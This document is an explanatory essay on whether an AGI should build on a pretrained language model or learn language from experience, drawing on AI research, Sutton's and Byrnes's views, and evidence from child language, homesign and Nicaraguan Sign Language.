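# Should an AGI be built on a pretrained language model or learn language from scratch?

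## What does it mean for a language model to be part of an AGI, and what does "from scratch" mean?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Large language models (LLMs) run ChatGPT and most other well-known AI products of the 2020s. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and researchers disagree about whether such a system should include a language model. Some hold that a general learning system would pick up language by itself, as children do, so a design that needs a ready-made language model must have a learning method that is not general. Others reply that a model already trained on human text is the cheapest and most capable starting point available, and that giving a system knowledge is not evidence that it lacks the ability to learn.

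The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because a language model can be "part of" an AGI in several ways and a system can learn "from scratch" in several senses. Distinguishing these meanings requires some background on how developers make language models.

### How developers make a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that represents the connection's strength. In a network that sorts photographs, a unit that responds to pointed ears might feed the "cat" unit with a weight of 0.9 and the "car" unit with a weight of −0.5. The weights start out random, and after each mistake a training algorithm shifts them slightly in the direction that would have made the mistake smaller. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of weights.

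A language model's mistakes are poor predictions of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the next token is "Paris" and the network gave it a probability of 1/2, the loss (minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability) is 1 bit. If the network gave it only 1/64, the loss is 6 bits. Training reduces the average loss.

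Pretraining is the first and largest round of this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field for policymakers, pretraining takes billions or trillions of examples, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and weeks or months. The result is a base model, which does little except continue whatever text it receives. Given "Ingredients: two eggs, a cup of flour", it continues with a recipe. Given an exam question, it may well continue with another exam question, because exams usually list one question after another.

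Developers then train the base model further, largely by reinforcement learning (RL), learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check. With an automatic check, the model might make twenty attempts at an algebra problem. A program gives 1 to each attempt that ends in the right answer and 0 to the rest, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. In a 2026 survey of rival approaches, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the news outlet Transformer credits automatically checked RL with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but adds that most of what the models know still comes from pretraining.

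Developers usually freeze a language model's weights after training. If a user mentions a dog named Biscuit, the model can use the name for the rest of the conversation because it is in the model's input. This is in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights. In a new conversation, the model won't have the name unless some outside memory supplies it. Continual learning would instead put new knowledge into the weights while the system is in use. Developers do retrain their models from time to time, but each retrained model is a new release, and its weights don't change until the next one.

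### What counts as an AGI

Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, writes that the term "AGI" spread after a 2005 book of research papers used it as a title, and that it still has no broadly accepted precise definition. Goertzel, who co-edited the book, does not think this matters much, since biologists have no precise definition of life either.

A workable definition of AGI, from Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* (2025), is an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of cognitive skill. They measure this with tests that psychologists use on people, and combine the results into a score from 0 to 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, rates the definition highly because it names its comparison group exactly. The systems of 2025 fell short of this standard. They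 did well in knowledge-heavy areas but had serious deficits in basic ones such as long-term memory storage.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects definitions of AGI based on human ability, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. It prefers definitions based on learning, because they offer a natural measure in how fast a system adapts to new tasks. One such definition describes a general learner, which can acquire any skill a human can from the kind of experience a human gets. Experience means the stream of observations, actions and rewards that comes from interacting with one's surroundings. The amount of experience matters too. Transformer points out that a teenager in Florida must log 50 supervised hours at the wheel to be eligible for a licence, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles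 on real roads and billions more in simulation.

How much it matters that a system uses a pretrained model depends largely on how AGI is defined. If the definition is based on what a system can do, it makes no difference whether the system learned French from a text corpus or from a year in Lyon. If it is based on how the system learns, the origin of its French is part of the evidence, because French acquired in pretraining may hide a weak learning method. Starting with French doesn't prove that the method is weak, though, since the system may still be excellent at learning Japanese.

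### Five roles for a pretrained model

A pretrained language model can stand in at least five relations to an AGI.

- It can be the whole system, or near enough, with further training and some software around it. Example: a coding agent such as Claude Code, in which a language model reads the files, plans the work and calls the tools.
- It can be the initialisation, meaning that it supplies the weights from which further learning starts. Example: a base model that goes on to learn mathematics from millions of automatically checked attempts.
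- It can be a module beside other modules. Example: a planning program that asks a language model what would happen if it took a certain action.
- It can be a teacher or tool that developers use only during training. Example: a language model that writes exercises for a new network, marks the answers, and has no place in the finished product.
- It can have no role. Example: a much more general successor to AlphaZero, the 2017 DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

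There is no sharp line between an LLM-centred system and one that uses an LLM as a component, because almost every AI product has parts besides the model. Even ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface and web access. Goertzel distinguishes the two by which part coordinates the rest and contributes most of the intelligence. By this test, a language model that sends its sums to a calculator program is still an LLM-centred system, but a system in which the language model answers queries from some other controller is not. Someone can think that LLMs will never become AGI and still want to include one in an AGI. Goertzel doubts that LLM-centred systems can reach human-capable AGI with realistic amounts of computing power, but finds it plausible that LLMs could be a significant component of one. A component here means any pretrained model that serves as one part of a larger system,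 whether or not its weights keep changing.

There is no sharp line between using a language model as the initialisation and using it as the whole system, and today's leading models arguably do both. The difference depends on how much the later learning contributes. After a small amount of RL, the system is still mostly a text predictor, though a better-behaved one. If the later learning went on for years and supplied most of the system's skill, the pretrained weights would be closer to a starting point. Even then, nobody could remove them from the finished system the way they could remove a separate module.

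Using a language model as a teacher is a problem for anyone who objects to human data. In distillation, a common technique, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions cases where as few as 1,000 examples were enough to fine-tune a highly capable model. A student that copies a language model's answers learns indirectly from the human text used to train that model. It learns much less from human text if the language model only builds practice environments and the student finds its own solutions.

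A design with no language model in it may still be closely related to one. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges the discoveries behind LLMs as an evolutionary tree. The tree runs from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 to the transformer, the 2017 network design that nearly all LLMs use, and then to chatbots and step-by-step reasoning. A new kind of AI could branch off at any of these points. If it branched off after the transformer, it would keep most of the engineering and drop only the text.

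### Four senses of "from scratch"

Engineers often use "from scratch" to mean that training begins with random weights. Every LLM meets this definition, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase in this sense when it estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In the dispute over AGI, however, such a system is the standard example of one that did not learn from scratch, because it was trained on human text.

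That suggests a second sense of "from scratch", in which the learner has no human behaviour to imitate, such as writing, recorded games or demonstrations. In a third sense, the learner has no built-in knowledge of the domain, such as the rules of a game or the grammar of a language. The strictest sense also removes human culture from the learner's surroundings, so it has no speakers, books or websites to learn from.

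Systems that pass one test can fail another.

| | Random weights | No human behaviour to imitate | No built-in knowledge of the domain | No human culture in the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM in pretraining | Yes | No | Yes, nearly: the same network design also handles images and sound | No |
| AlphaZero learning chess | Yes | Yes | No: programmers supplied the rules | Yes, apart from chess itself |
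| Child learning English | No: genes shape the brain's wiring | Partly: no ready-made corpus, but plenty of people to copy | Yes for English, no for faces | No |

The argument against pretrained models relies on the example of children, who learn language from scratch in the sense that they are born knowing no words. But children are born with a prior, which is what a learner already assumes or tends to do before new evidence arrives. Transformer cites the finding that newborns only minutes old prefer blobs arranged like a smiling face to other abstract patterns. Evolution may have supplied a good deal more, though linguists have long argued over how much of it is specific to language. A base model also has a prior, which it gets from text rather than evolution.

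Children learn English from people who speak it to them and correct them, rather than inventing it. A child without such people would pass the strictest test of learning from scratch, but would have no English to learn. The comparison with children therefore favours a system that starts without a language model and learns language from its surroundings. It does not support the hope that a system could work out a human language without hearing or reading any. In the AGI debate, "learning from scratch" normally means starting with random weights and no corpus of human behaviour to imitate. An agent that started this way and later found and read human writing on its own would still qualify.

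### From GPT-3 to the dispute of 2025

*Building AGI Using Language Models*, by the researcher Leo Gao, is one of the first concrete plans for an AGI that contains a language model. It appeared in August 2020, a few months after OpenAI presented GPT-3, then the largest model of its kind. Gao acknowledged that GPT-3 was not an AGI, because it had no memory of past interactions and could not follow goals. But it had the beginnings of a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of an agent's own actions. He reasoned that a model first gets better at predicting text mostly by learning grammar and spelling. Once it has nearly perfected those, it can only improve further by learning logical consistency, how people behave, and eventually how the world works. The limit on this improvement is the Shannon entropy of language, H = −Σ p(x) log p(x), which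 is the average number of bits of real unpredictability in a text. A model that reached this limit would write text that no one could tell from a human's.

Gao then wrapped a search program around the model. The program describes the current situation in words and prompts the model to list possible actions. For each action, it prompts the model to predict what would happen next and what the agent could do after that, and repeats this to build many imagined sequences. The model also estimates the reward each sequence would bring. The program estimates an action's value by averaging the rewards of all sequences that begin with it, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. The model also breaks broad actions into smaller steps and translates them into code or keystrokes. The design depends on larger models having much better world models, which Gao called the assumption most likely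 to be wrong. GPT-3 was not good enough, and nobody knew how close to the entropy limit a model would have to get.

Later tests of the assumption on small models gave mixed results. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which a small GPT-style network, trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board. In a more recent experiment, networks that gave nearly flawless driving directions for New York had an internal map full of impossible routes. The AI agents of 2026 keep Gao's combination of a language model with memory and tools, but they mostly rely on the model for planning and omit the outer search.

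Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, sorted possibilities for the first AGI by their distance from existing LLMs in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), labelling them A to F. A and B are LLMs proper. C is a broad category of systems that resemble or involve LLMs, and would include many designs that use a language model as initialisation or as a module. D covers quite different algorithms that still use deep neural networks, and E covers those that don't. His term "LLM plateau-ists" refers to people who expect A, B and usually C to stall before they transform the world. He counted himself among them and thought E the most likely outcome. In June 2026 he took back the word "plateau". On this view, just as chess engines get stronger every year but still will not take over the world, LLMs may keep improving at some things while staying bad at others that matter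 more.

This was a minority position among people who worked on AI safety. Byrnes estimated in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that probably more than 95% of them saw LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence. Outside that field, the doubters included Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, who in 2023 called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI.

The argument reached a much larger audience in September 2025, when Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that intelligence comes from an agent's own experience and that imitating human text is the wrong place to start. Patel did not accept all of this, but his *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argued that models then lacked the capabilities needed for broad economic value, and put AGI a decade or two away. In April 2026 David Silver, a former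 doctoral student of Sutton's who had led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, raised more than $1 billion for a company that aims to reach superintelligence without imitating human data.

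## Why would a general learner not need a pretrained language model?

The argument against building on a language model starts from the definition of a general learner and runs in four steps.

1. A general learner can acquire any skill that humans acquire, from the kind of experience humans get.
2. Humans acquire language from experience.
3. A general learner would therefore acquire language from experience.
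4. If developers have to give a system language ready-made, its learner is therefore not general.

Step 1 is a definition and step 2 is a claim about people. Step 3 follows from them, and step 4 follows from step 3 because if every general learner picks up language, a learner that can't isn't general. The logic is sound, but people disagree about whether language is a skill like any other, and about what follows when a design includes a language model.

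*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version of step 3 for reinforcement learning. It hypothesises that maximising reward is enough to drive the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence, including language. An agent that lives among people who warn, bargain and make promises in words will earn more reward if it understands them, so a good enough learner should come to understand them. This only applies where language helps the agent earn reward, and an agent alone on an island would have no reason to learn it. The hypothesis also leaves open how long the learning would take, and therefore how much it would cost.

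### Weakness, redundancy and harm

People tend to draw three conclusions from this argument without separating them. The first is that a language model is a sign of a poor learning method, because the developers must have included it to compensate. The second is that it is redundant, because a general learner would learn language anyway. The third is that it makes the system worse.

A pupil who brings a calculator to a maths lesson may be unable to multiply, or she may multiply well and use it only to save time. In either case, the calculator could be stopping her from learning. Similarly, an AI built on a pretrained language model may be unable to acquire language without it, or it may be able to, which would make the model redundant. These two explanations can't both be true, but the model could be harmful under either.

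*AI Learning Efficiency*, a page from Wellesley College's computer science department, comes close to the weakness conclusion. It argues that learning is so central to intelligence that a poor learner probably shouldn't count as generally intelligent. But it is criticizing LLMs themselves, which need far more words than any child hears. A larger system could combine a language model that learned slowly with another part that learns fast, and the language model's inefficiency would be little evidence of how efficiently the other part learns.

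The 2025 paper *Position*, which holds that general intelligence requires reward-based pretraining, claims that starting from an LLM does harm because LLMs tie their reasoning to their knowledge, which limits how well the reasoning transfers to new contexts. The four steps do not support that claim. A fully general learner could still suffer from a bad start, so the claim of harm needs separate evidence.

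### Squirrels, brains and simulated childhoods

In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and called language "a small veneer on the surface". A squirrel learns to predict the results of its actions and to prefer the ones that get it food, without being shown examples of correct behaviour. He thinks people learn in basically the same way, with language and culture as late additions, so a researcher who wants to understand intelligence should start with what people and squirrels have in common.

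Sutton applies this even to school. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he points out that a teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris but can't tell the child which muscles to move to say "Paris". Javed, a former student of Sutton's who co-founded the company Oak Lab with him, adds that if he moved his own mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, a very different sound would probably come out. Each speaker has to find the right movements by trying. This is a good argument about pronunciation but a weaker one about knowledge, because the child learned the name of the capital from the teacher and couldn't have learned it by practicing sounds.

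The share of intelligence that language accounts for is also uncertain. In the 2026 podcast, Sutton put it at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", which is much more than a veneer, and neither description is based on a measurement.

A more serious difficulty with squirrels is that they have lived alongside people for a very long time without learning a human language. By the definition in step 1, a squirrel is therefore not a general learner, however well it learns other things. Sutton's case requires that whatever a child has and a squirrel lacks is small or easy to add. If the difference is mostly size, researchers could build a system with a squirrel's abilities, make it bigger and expect it to learn language. If the difference is a more specific talent, the bigger system might only get better at what squirrels can already do.

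In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues instead from the human brain. He describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings, with about 100 million repeating units. The plan for the whole brain has to fit in a rather small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet with this one design, unmodified, people went from living on the African savannah to inventing farming, computers and rockets.

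Byrnes expects an AGI to learn a new line of work, such as industrial design, without anyone adapting it to the job. He contrasts this with the views of economists, who expect human engineers to do the adapting, and of people who expect LLMs to become AGI, who think other AIs will eventually do it. His model is human learning. The world's 8 billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design can figure it out. People can also learn to control an unfamiliar remote-operated robot, improving rapidly within a few hours. Byrnes expects a single AGI design to be able to learn new jobs and new bodies in the same way. On this view, a special module for language seems as unnecessary as one for industrial design.

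The brain shows that a general learner is possible, but it is weaker evidence about where a learner's starting weights should come from. The person who masters the robot in a few hours has already spent decades moving objects around and can probably read the manual. If a system built on a pretrained language model mastered the same robot in the same time, it would meet Byrnes's standard just as well. Byrnes doesn't expect LLMs to get that far, but the one-design argument doesn't establish that prediction.

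Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, agrees that AGI will be a universal learner like the brain, and compares an LLM to one brain region. Large networks that learn by predicting their input develop internal features much like those in particular brain regions. Researchers had shown this most clearly for vision and were extending the finding to the brain's language areas. A complete brain-like agent could therefore develop its own counterpart to an LLM.

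Cannell would raise such agents in "simboxes", closed simulated worlds where developers could test whether an agent is safe as well as capable. The agents would have to cooperate and compete to survive, so they would have to learn to predict one another. Cannell thinks a universal learner's environment largely determines what it becomes, so an AGI that grew up in human culture would learn human languages and absorb human knowledge. The post is a design sketch and reports no agent that learned a language this way.

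An agent growing up in a simulation also needs someone to talk to. People could do this, but a child hears years of conversation, and few volunteers would stay that long. A language model is the obvious substitute. Cannell's simplest simbox is a text adventure in which an LLM runs the world and describes it to the agents. The project would then still need a language model, though not inside the agent.

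### Needing a language model and finding one cheaper

Step 4 is about developers who *have to* supply language, but an outsider can see only that they *did* supply it. Concluding that their learner is weak also requires assuming that developers add a language model only when the learner can't manage without it. But engineers often add things they could do without. A taxi firm that hires only licensed drivers does so to avoid paying for lessons, not because it believes its other applicants can't learn to drive.

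Sutton has described a future in which nearly every AI would start with knowledge it did not learn. Sutton told Patel that each human child has to learn about the world afresh, whereas a digital mind could do it once and then serve as the starting point for the next one, which would be "a huge savings". Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that, instead of spending a fortune to retrain robots from the internet, their makers would copy an existing robot and let the copy keep learning.

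A copy of a trained learner would speak fluent English from the start without having learned a word itself. But it would have the same ability to learn as the original, which learned English from experience, so ready-made language can't be a reliable sign of a weak learner.

Sutton could answer that the copied knowledge came from an agent's own experience, while an LLM's came from human writing. He does think this matters, and expects copying between machines to be much more important than learning from people. But the source of the knowledge affects how good it is, not how general the learner is.

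Sutton told Sequoia Capital that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that it and learning "should be friends". He objects that, in practice, researchers who begin with human knowledge become attached to it and neglect learning, a pattern he described in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Javed said developers can do as much pretraining as they like, and that the big disagreement is over their not letting the model learn afterwards. A pretrained model whose weights kept changing would address Javed's objection.

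Sutton has another objection, which would rule out language models even as a starting point. When Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a good prior for later learning, Sutton replied that a prior must be a first guess at some truth that experience can reveal. A chess player's hunch that a move is strong is a prior, because the rest of the game will show whether it was. An LLM has learned what people tend to say, but an ordinary conversation doesn't reveal what the right thing to say would have been. Sutton therefore concludes that an LLM has no prior knowledge.

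This description fits a base model reasonably well, but much less so once developers add a reward. If a base model predicts that a certain step is likely to come next in a proof, and an automatic checker then rewards correct proofs, the prediction serves as a first guess about what will earn the reward, and the checker can show it to be wrong. Sutton grants that systems for mathematics can have a goal in this sense, but he considers the physical world different because an agent there has to learn the consequences of its actions instead of calculating them. Even so, a household robot trained on a million recipes has a fair first guess about what happens to an egg in boiling water, and it can soon test that guess by boiling one.

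Two arguments for starting over remain, and neither depends on step 4. The first is technical: Oak Lab's planned algorithms would learn how quickly each weight should change, alongside everything else. Javed doesn't think developers could take a finished model and begin updating it this way, so the company would train a new model from scratch.

The other reason is cost. Byrnes guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that a brain-like learner could reach human level from random weights on something like one consumer gaming graphics card. If he is right, a pretrained model would save its users very little money. It would save them a lot if learning from experience turns out to need a data centre and ten years of simulated childhood. The case for a pretrained model as a shortcut therefore depends on how much learning from scratch would cost, which nobody knows because nobody has built such a learner yet.

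### The removal test

One can test whether a system needs its language model or merely uses it by removing the model, giving the rest of the system the kind of experience a child gets, and seeing whether it regains language.

Imagine two household robots. With their language models in place, each correctly follows 95 out of 100 spoken requests.

The first robot works like Leo Gao's 2020 design, in which a fixed search program uses a frozen language model. Without the language model, the program has nothing to search through, so the robot can't follow requests. It still can't after living with a talkative family for five years, because no part of it changes with experience.

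The second robot has a learner that constantly predicts what it will see and hear next, tries things out and adjusts its weights. The robot uses its language model only to interpret speech. On its first day without the model, it follows 3 out of 100 requests, mostly by looking where people point. But it learns that the sound "cup" often comes just before someone reaches for a cup, and that fetching the cup pleases people. After a year it follows 30 out of 100 requests, and after five years it follows 90.

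Before their language models were removed, nobody could have told the two robots apart by their performance or by whether they contained a language model. The conclusion that the robot is weak is right about the first but wrong about the second, whose makers used a language model to save five years. Whether the model was redundant in the second robot depends on whether saving five years matters.

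The test can mislead if removing the language model also removes the system's ability to learn. A person without a cortex would never learn to speak, but that doesn't show that people aren't general learners, because removing the cortex removes the learner along with what it has learned. Similarly, an AI system's language model might do most of its learning as well as most of its talking. A fairer test would erase the language model's knowledge by resetting its weights to random values, but let the system keep whatever learning procedure it normally uses. The first robot still fails this test because it has no such procedure.

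The test also has to specify the amount and kind of experience. An LLM would regain language if its developers reset the weights and ran pretraining again, but it would learn from trillions of words of text, which is very different from a child's experience. If a pretrained model supplied the starting weights for the whole system, developers would have to repeat all of the training from random weights to run the test, and a failure might only mean that they had stopped too soon.

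Human brains pass something like this test for the senses. Javed told Sequoia Capital about people who completely lose proprioception, the internal sense of where one's limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can relearn by watching their feet. Cannell gives the example of people who grow up blind, whose brain modules for vision can learn to locate objects by echo. These cases show that the brain can rebuild a skill after losing something the skill normally depends on, and that it can use the same modules for a different purpose. They are weaker evidence about language, because the patients lost a stream of information but kept everything else they knew, whereas a robot without its language model loses the knowledge itself.

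### Is language an ordinary skill?

Step 2 treats language as one skill among many, like swimming. But someone who can't swim can still think about almost anything, and it is less obvious that someone without language can. If general thinking comes from language, a designer can't build a general thinker first and have it learn language later.

In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Rothschild (2024) defends a version of this view with evidence from AI. Neural networks have learned to recognise faces, play Go and drive cars without any text, but only systems trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects, such as physics, numbers and other people's intentions. Rothschild doesn't think this is just because the other systems have narrower tasks. Companies have worked hard on game-playing AI, and it still needed far more practice than a person to master each new game.

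His explanation is that language compresses. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up roughly 200 bits, while a 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a poor video call, takes about 12 million. The video also records the thief's jacket, the weather and the colour of the wall. A system predicting what happens next from video must work out which details matter before it can reason about them. The writer of a sentence has already done most of that selection, so general reasoning in language takes little enough computation for a neural network to manage.

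Rothschild says a system with no language training would prove him wrong if, for example, it continued videos in a way that showed a good grasp of causes, intentions and numbers, or if it learned new games as fast as people do. When he lightly revised the chapter in May 2026, he wrote that newer world models deserved discussion but would not significantly change the argument.

Smart and Clowes (2026) argue in *Building AGI One Word at a Time* that language is useful because it helps a system build and use aids outside its head, as people do with notebooks and diagrams. They suggest that an AGI might need to be good at only one thing, building such aids for itself. LLMs already do this, using their skill with language to make up for abilities the network lacks. A model can write out its reasoning and use each line to work out the next. A model that can't see can send an image to a separate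 vision program and ask about the contents. A model that is bad at counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", because it handles text in chunks larger than letters, can write a three-line program that counts them.

Both arguments give good reasons to want language in an AGI, but neither shows that the language must come from pretraining. A robot that learned English from a family could also write notes and programs, and would get the same compression. Rothschild himself accepts that infants and animals reason about several domains without words, and that people form many concepts, such as objects and causes, before they have words for them. He thinks language makes some kinds of reasoning much easier and may be necessary for a few ideas. For instance, people seem to need a system of counting symbols to grasp exact quantities such as four or five.

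So a learner can be general before it can reason generally. A baby can't follow an argument about tax, but it can grow into someone who does, and the definition in step 1 requires only that. The four steps still hold, but the order of events changes. The learner has to acquire language before it is otherwise finished, because much of its later thinking will depend on language.

Rothschild points out another limitation of the AI record. An LLM learns language together with an enormous amount of information that people have written down, so we can't tell from its success how much of the benefit comes from having words and how much from having that information.

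Lacking that accumulated knowledge may be the bigger obstacle for a system that starts from scratch. Patel gave Sutton an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. To live by hunting seals in the Arctic, a person has to know how to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it isn't poisonous. Nobody could work all this out alone, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying a small thing on top of trial and error. It doesn't look small for the learner. Cannell observes that if von Neumann or Einstein had grown up in a village around 400 BCE, they might at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more likely a farmer. They would have had the same brains but much less accumulated knowledge to learn from.

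Asked about the 10,000 years of knowledge that people now absorb at school, Javed told Sequoia Capital that AI systems should encounter human culture during their lives and learn from it, as a person from 1,000 years ago could if they arrived today. This keeps the learner general and means it doesn't have to reinvent chemistry. It also makes the two sides closer than they usually sound, because a system that learns this way will eventually read much of what an LLM reads in pretraining. The system will read it later, when it already has purposes of its own and can check some of what it reads against the world. It first has to learn enough language from experience to be able to read.

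## Can language be learned from experience alone?

Every child who learns to talk shows that a system can learn language from experience, and with very little data by the standards of AI. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza et al., 2026) lists three estimates of how many words children have heard by age five, which are 6 million, 30 million and 60 million. At the middle rate, a child will have heard about 60 million words by age ten.

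The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or 450,000 for each word the ten-year-old has heard. The ratio is about 200,000 using the highest estimate of how many words children hear, and 2 million using the lowest. It used to be much smaller. According to BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla was trained on well over 10,000 words for each word a 13-year-old has heard.

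These ratios exaggerate how much text a model needs just to learn English, because Qwen3's data covers 119 languages, a lot of computer code, and much of what people have written about subjects such as chemistry and football. A word count also leaves out the child's ten years of sights, sounds and touch. Sight can't be essential, though, because blind children learn to talk.

### Children with no language to copy

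Deaf children who grow up in hearing families that know no sign language make up their own gestures, which researchers call homesign. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* follows one such boy in Nicaragua, "Julio", from age 7 to 12. According to his teacher, he didn't go to school between the ages of 9 and 11. Even so, his handshapes, which at first depicted objects, developed into a system that marked grammatical contrasts.

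Homesign usually stops short of a full language. English speakers describe a ball's movement with one word for its manner ("roll") and another for its path ("down"). *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* describes a study in which Turkish homesigners merged manner and path into a single gesture for about half of such events, and expressed only the path for another 35%. Unlike children who learn an established sign language, they rarely strung separate gestures together.

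Nicaraguan Sign Language emerged after homesigners met at school. A school in Managua had 25 deaf pupils in 1974 and 251 by 1983, according to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*. The teachers concentrated on lip-reading in Spanish, but the children could sign to one another outside class. *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil*, which compares this case with a newer village sign language, reports that the children began to agree on signs in places like the school bus and the playground.

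Younger children then learned the language from older ones and made it more systematic. If a signer acts out a story in which one man walks while another eats, the audience may think a single man is doing both. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* traces how signers first solved this by naming each character and later by giving each character a place in the space around the signer.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes cites the Nicaraguan children as evidence that a group of children will create a grammar if nobody gives them one. They are a strong counterexample to the idea that a learner needs a corpus, but they also needed one another. A homesigner's relatives use the gestures only with the homesigner, whereas the pupils in Managua had dozens of partners who all used the same signs, and a new class of younger learners joined them every year. To repeat this with machines, a developer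 would need a population of them with something to talk about.

Homesigners also show what people miss without a shared language. In a typical false-belief test, one person puts an object away and leaves, another person moves it, and the participant has to predict where the first person will look for it. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that adult homesigners did worse on such tests than the first generation of Nicaraguan signers, although the tests required little language and the homesigners had watched people all their lives. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes similar delays in deaf children who got access to a language late. This supports Rothschild's view that language helps people reason, at least about other people's minds.

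The best-known case of extreme deprivation is Genie, a Californian girl whose father kept her in near-total isolation until she was 13. After her rescue in 1970, she learned many words but little grammar. Her father had also abused and underfed her, so nobody can tell how much of her trouble with grammar came from the lack of language. The homesigners are better evidence because most of them grew up in ordinary families.

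### How much do children already know?

Children may need so little data because they are born with some knowledge of how languages work. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued for this in the 1960s, in what is now called the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front: "Is the man who is tall happy?" A child could have guessed that the first "is" moves, which would give "Is the man who tall is happy?" Both rules work for simple sentences such as "The man is happy".

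Children rarely hear sentences that could show which of the two rules is right. Yang and colleagues cite a count in which these make up less than 0.1% of speech to children, and in their own sample the figure is about 0.2%. Yet in one study, children between about four and a half and six got such questions right 80% of the time. Chomsky concluded that children must have an inborn, language-specific bias against the wrong rule.

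A child can hear even a rare kind of sentence thousands of times. If the average sentence is five words long, a five-year-old who has heard 30 million words has heard 6 million sentences, and 0.1% of those is 6,000. The argument therefore depends on how much a learner can infer from a few thousand examples and from all the other sentences that give indirect evidence about the rule.

Any learner needs some bias to go beyond its examples. Partly for this reason, *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) argues that neither people nor LLMs are general learners. Its definition is stricter than the one in the AGI debate, which allows a general learner to find some languages easier than others. The paper also points out that LLM designs have gone through something like natural selection, because companies and academics have tried a huge number and kept the ones that did best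 with language. An LLM's success is therefore poor evidence about what a learner with no bias toward language could do.

Supporters of pretrained models can also answer the example of children by pointing to inborn knowledge. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals owe most of their abilities to evolution, since many can do impressive things soon after birth. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar point on Patel's podcast in October 2025. He said that a newborn zebra can run within minutes, and he called pretraining a "crappy evolution". On this view, a machine that starts from random weights would have to learn in one lifetime what animals took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

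But the genome is too small for evolution to have worked the way pretraining does. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes. An LLM with 100 billion weights of 2 bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes. Zador calculated that a full list of the connections in a human brain would need about a million times more information than the genome can hold. So a baby can inherit only compact instructions for growing a brain, not the equivalent of trained weights.

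This fits Byrnes's hypothesis that the cortex is a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Experiments on ferrets also support it. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that area developed cells that respond to the orientation of lines, like those in the visual cortex. Byrnes expects older parts of the brain, such as the brainstem, to instead start with inborn drives and reflexes, which could include an interest in faces and voices.

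The genome still has plenty of room for a bias toward certain kinds of grammar. A thorough printed grammar of English takes up only a few megabytes. Even the single-letter differences between people and chimpanzees, about 35 million of them, could hold 9 megabytes, though most seem to have no effect. The size of the genome rules out anything like an inborn LLM, but it doesn't show whether Chomsky was right. For an AGI designer, Chomsky's view would mean adding a compact bias to the learner, much less than pretraining it on trillions of words.

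### Do children imitate?

A learner born with the right biases still has to get English from the people around it, and Sutton and Patel disagreed about how. Patel said that children start by imitating, for example by trying to make the sounds their mother makes. "No, of course not," Sutton replied. He sees trial and error in infants, who wave their hands and move their eyes without being shown how. He added that psychologists know of no basic animal learning process called imitation, and that school is an exception that nobody should base a theory on.

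Patel and Sutton were partly talking about different things. Patel was thinking of the target sound, which a baby gets from other people. Sutton allowed that infants may want to make the same sounds as adults, but he was thinking of the mouth movements, as in his example of a child learning to say "Paris".

Sutton's claim about animals is too strong. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and practises for weeks until his own is close to it. Finches that grow up without a tutor sing an abnormal song. In 2009 Fehér and colleagues had young finches learn from these untutored birds, and each later generation learn from the one before. Within three or four generations the song was close to that of wild finches. Something similar happened in Managua, where each new group of deaf children improved on the signing it had copied from the previous group.

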